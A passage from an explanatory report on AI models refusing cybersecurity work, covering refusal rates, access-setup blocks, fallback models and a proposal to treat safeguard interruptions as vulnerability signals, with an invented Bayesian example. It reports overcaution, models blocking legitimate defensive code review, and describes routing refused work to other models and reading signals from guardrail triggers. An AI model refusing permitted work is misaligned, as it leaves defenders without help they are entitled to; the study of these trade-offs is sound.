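Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers but keeps the model's refusal training, so the training caused nearly all the refusals of these requests. A user who gets past one restriction can still run into the other. Blue could still be useful for defence despite the 2.0% figure, because the test includes requests that few people reviewing their own code would make. One asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored cookies.

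Training a model to refuse less doesn't necessarily make it a better reviewer. In an OpenAI test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI thinks this is because GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

Anthropic itself warned in its July rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that approved users might still find legitimate work blocked, and it repeated the warning in the October version. In a September email that Fintable (2026) published, Anthropic told an applicant how to report such a block for review. Some blocks result from how access is set up. Approval covers only one account, so someone who works from a personal account instead of the company's is treated as unapproved. In some products, an administrator also has to switch the access on.

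Bianco recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. This is sensible whether or not the restrictions are justified, because a team that has never measured refusals may first encounter them during an attack. To have a fallback, though, a team needs to be able to run a capable open model or pay someone who can.

### Can a refusal point to a flaw?

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike proposed that defenders use refusals to help find vulnerabilities, because a safeguard interrupting a model's work on some code can be a sign that the code has a problem. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls this "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery."

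This could work with classifiers that also check answers, like Fable 5's, because they may interrupt the model when it begins to explain a serious flaw. The defender doesn't see the explanation but learns that the code may have such a flaw.

How much the defender learns depends on how often the safeguard also interrupts work on safe code. Suppose that 10% of files have a serious flaw, and that the safeguard blocks 60% of reviews of flawed files and 20% of reviews of safe ones (all invented). The chance that a blocked file is flawed is then

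$$\frac{0.10\times 0.60}{0.10\times 0.60 + 0.90\times 0.20} = 25\%$$

This is two and a half times the starting chance, so a team with little time should check the blocked files first. But if the safeguard reacts only to the wording of the request, it will block flawed and safe files equally often, and the chance that a blocked file is flawed stays at 10%. The competition study suggests that the request itself has a large influence on what gets blocked. A defender should send every file with the same neutral prompt and resend the blocked ones, so that differences in blocking are more likely to come from the code.

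Even a reliable signal wouldn't show where the flaw is or how to repair it, and a file that passes may still be dangerous. Attackers could also use the signal on any open-source project. Triggering safeguards on purpose is risky for the defender too, because OpenAI may review a user's other conversations after suspicious behaviour and can suspend the account. The signal seems useful mainly for deciding where to send a human reviewer or an open model once a request has been blocked.

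### Counting the flaws left behind

This evidence consists of counts and descriptions of refusals. No study found so far measures how many vulnerabilities remain in software because a model refused to help. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have come closer to measuring this, but they don't report the result.

Refusals could leave far fewer flaws in place than the refusal rates suggest. In an invented example, a model would find 60 flaws in a set of projects if it did every review, but it refuses a fifth of the reviews. If nobody does anything about the refusals, 12 of those flaws remain. If developers take three quarters of the refused reviews to another model that is just as good, only 3 remain.

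Hugging Face and Ng's team both switched models and finished the work, so neither case documents a flaw that stayed unfixed. Both teams are also unusually well equipped. A developer who gives up after a refusal and releases the software anyway is unlikely to write about it, and may never learn about any flaws it contains. To measure the harm, researchers could give developers projects with known flaws, let half use a model with its safeguards on and the other half use the same model with them off, and count the flaws in what each group releases. Both groups should be free to use other tools, as they would be at work.
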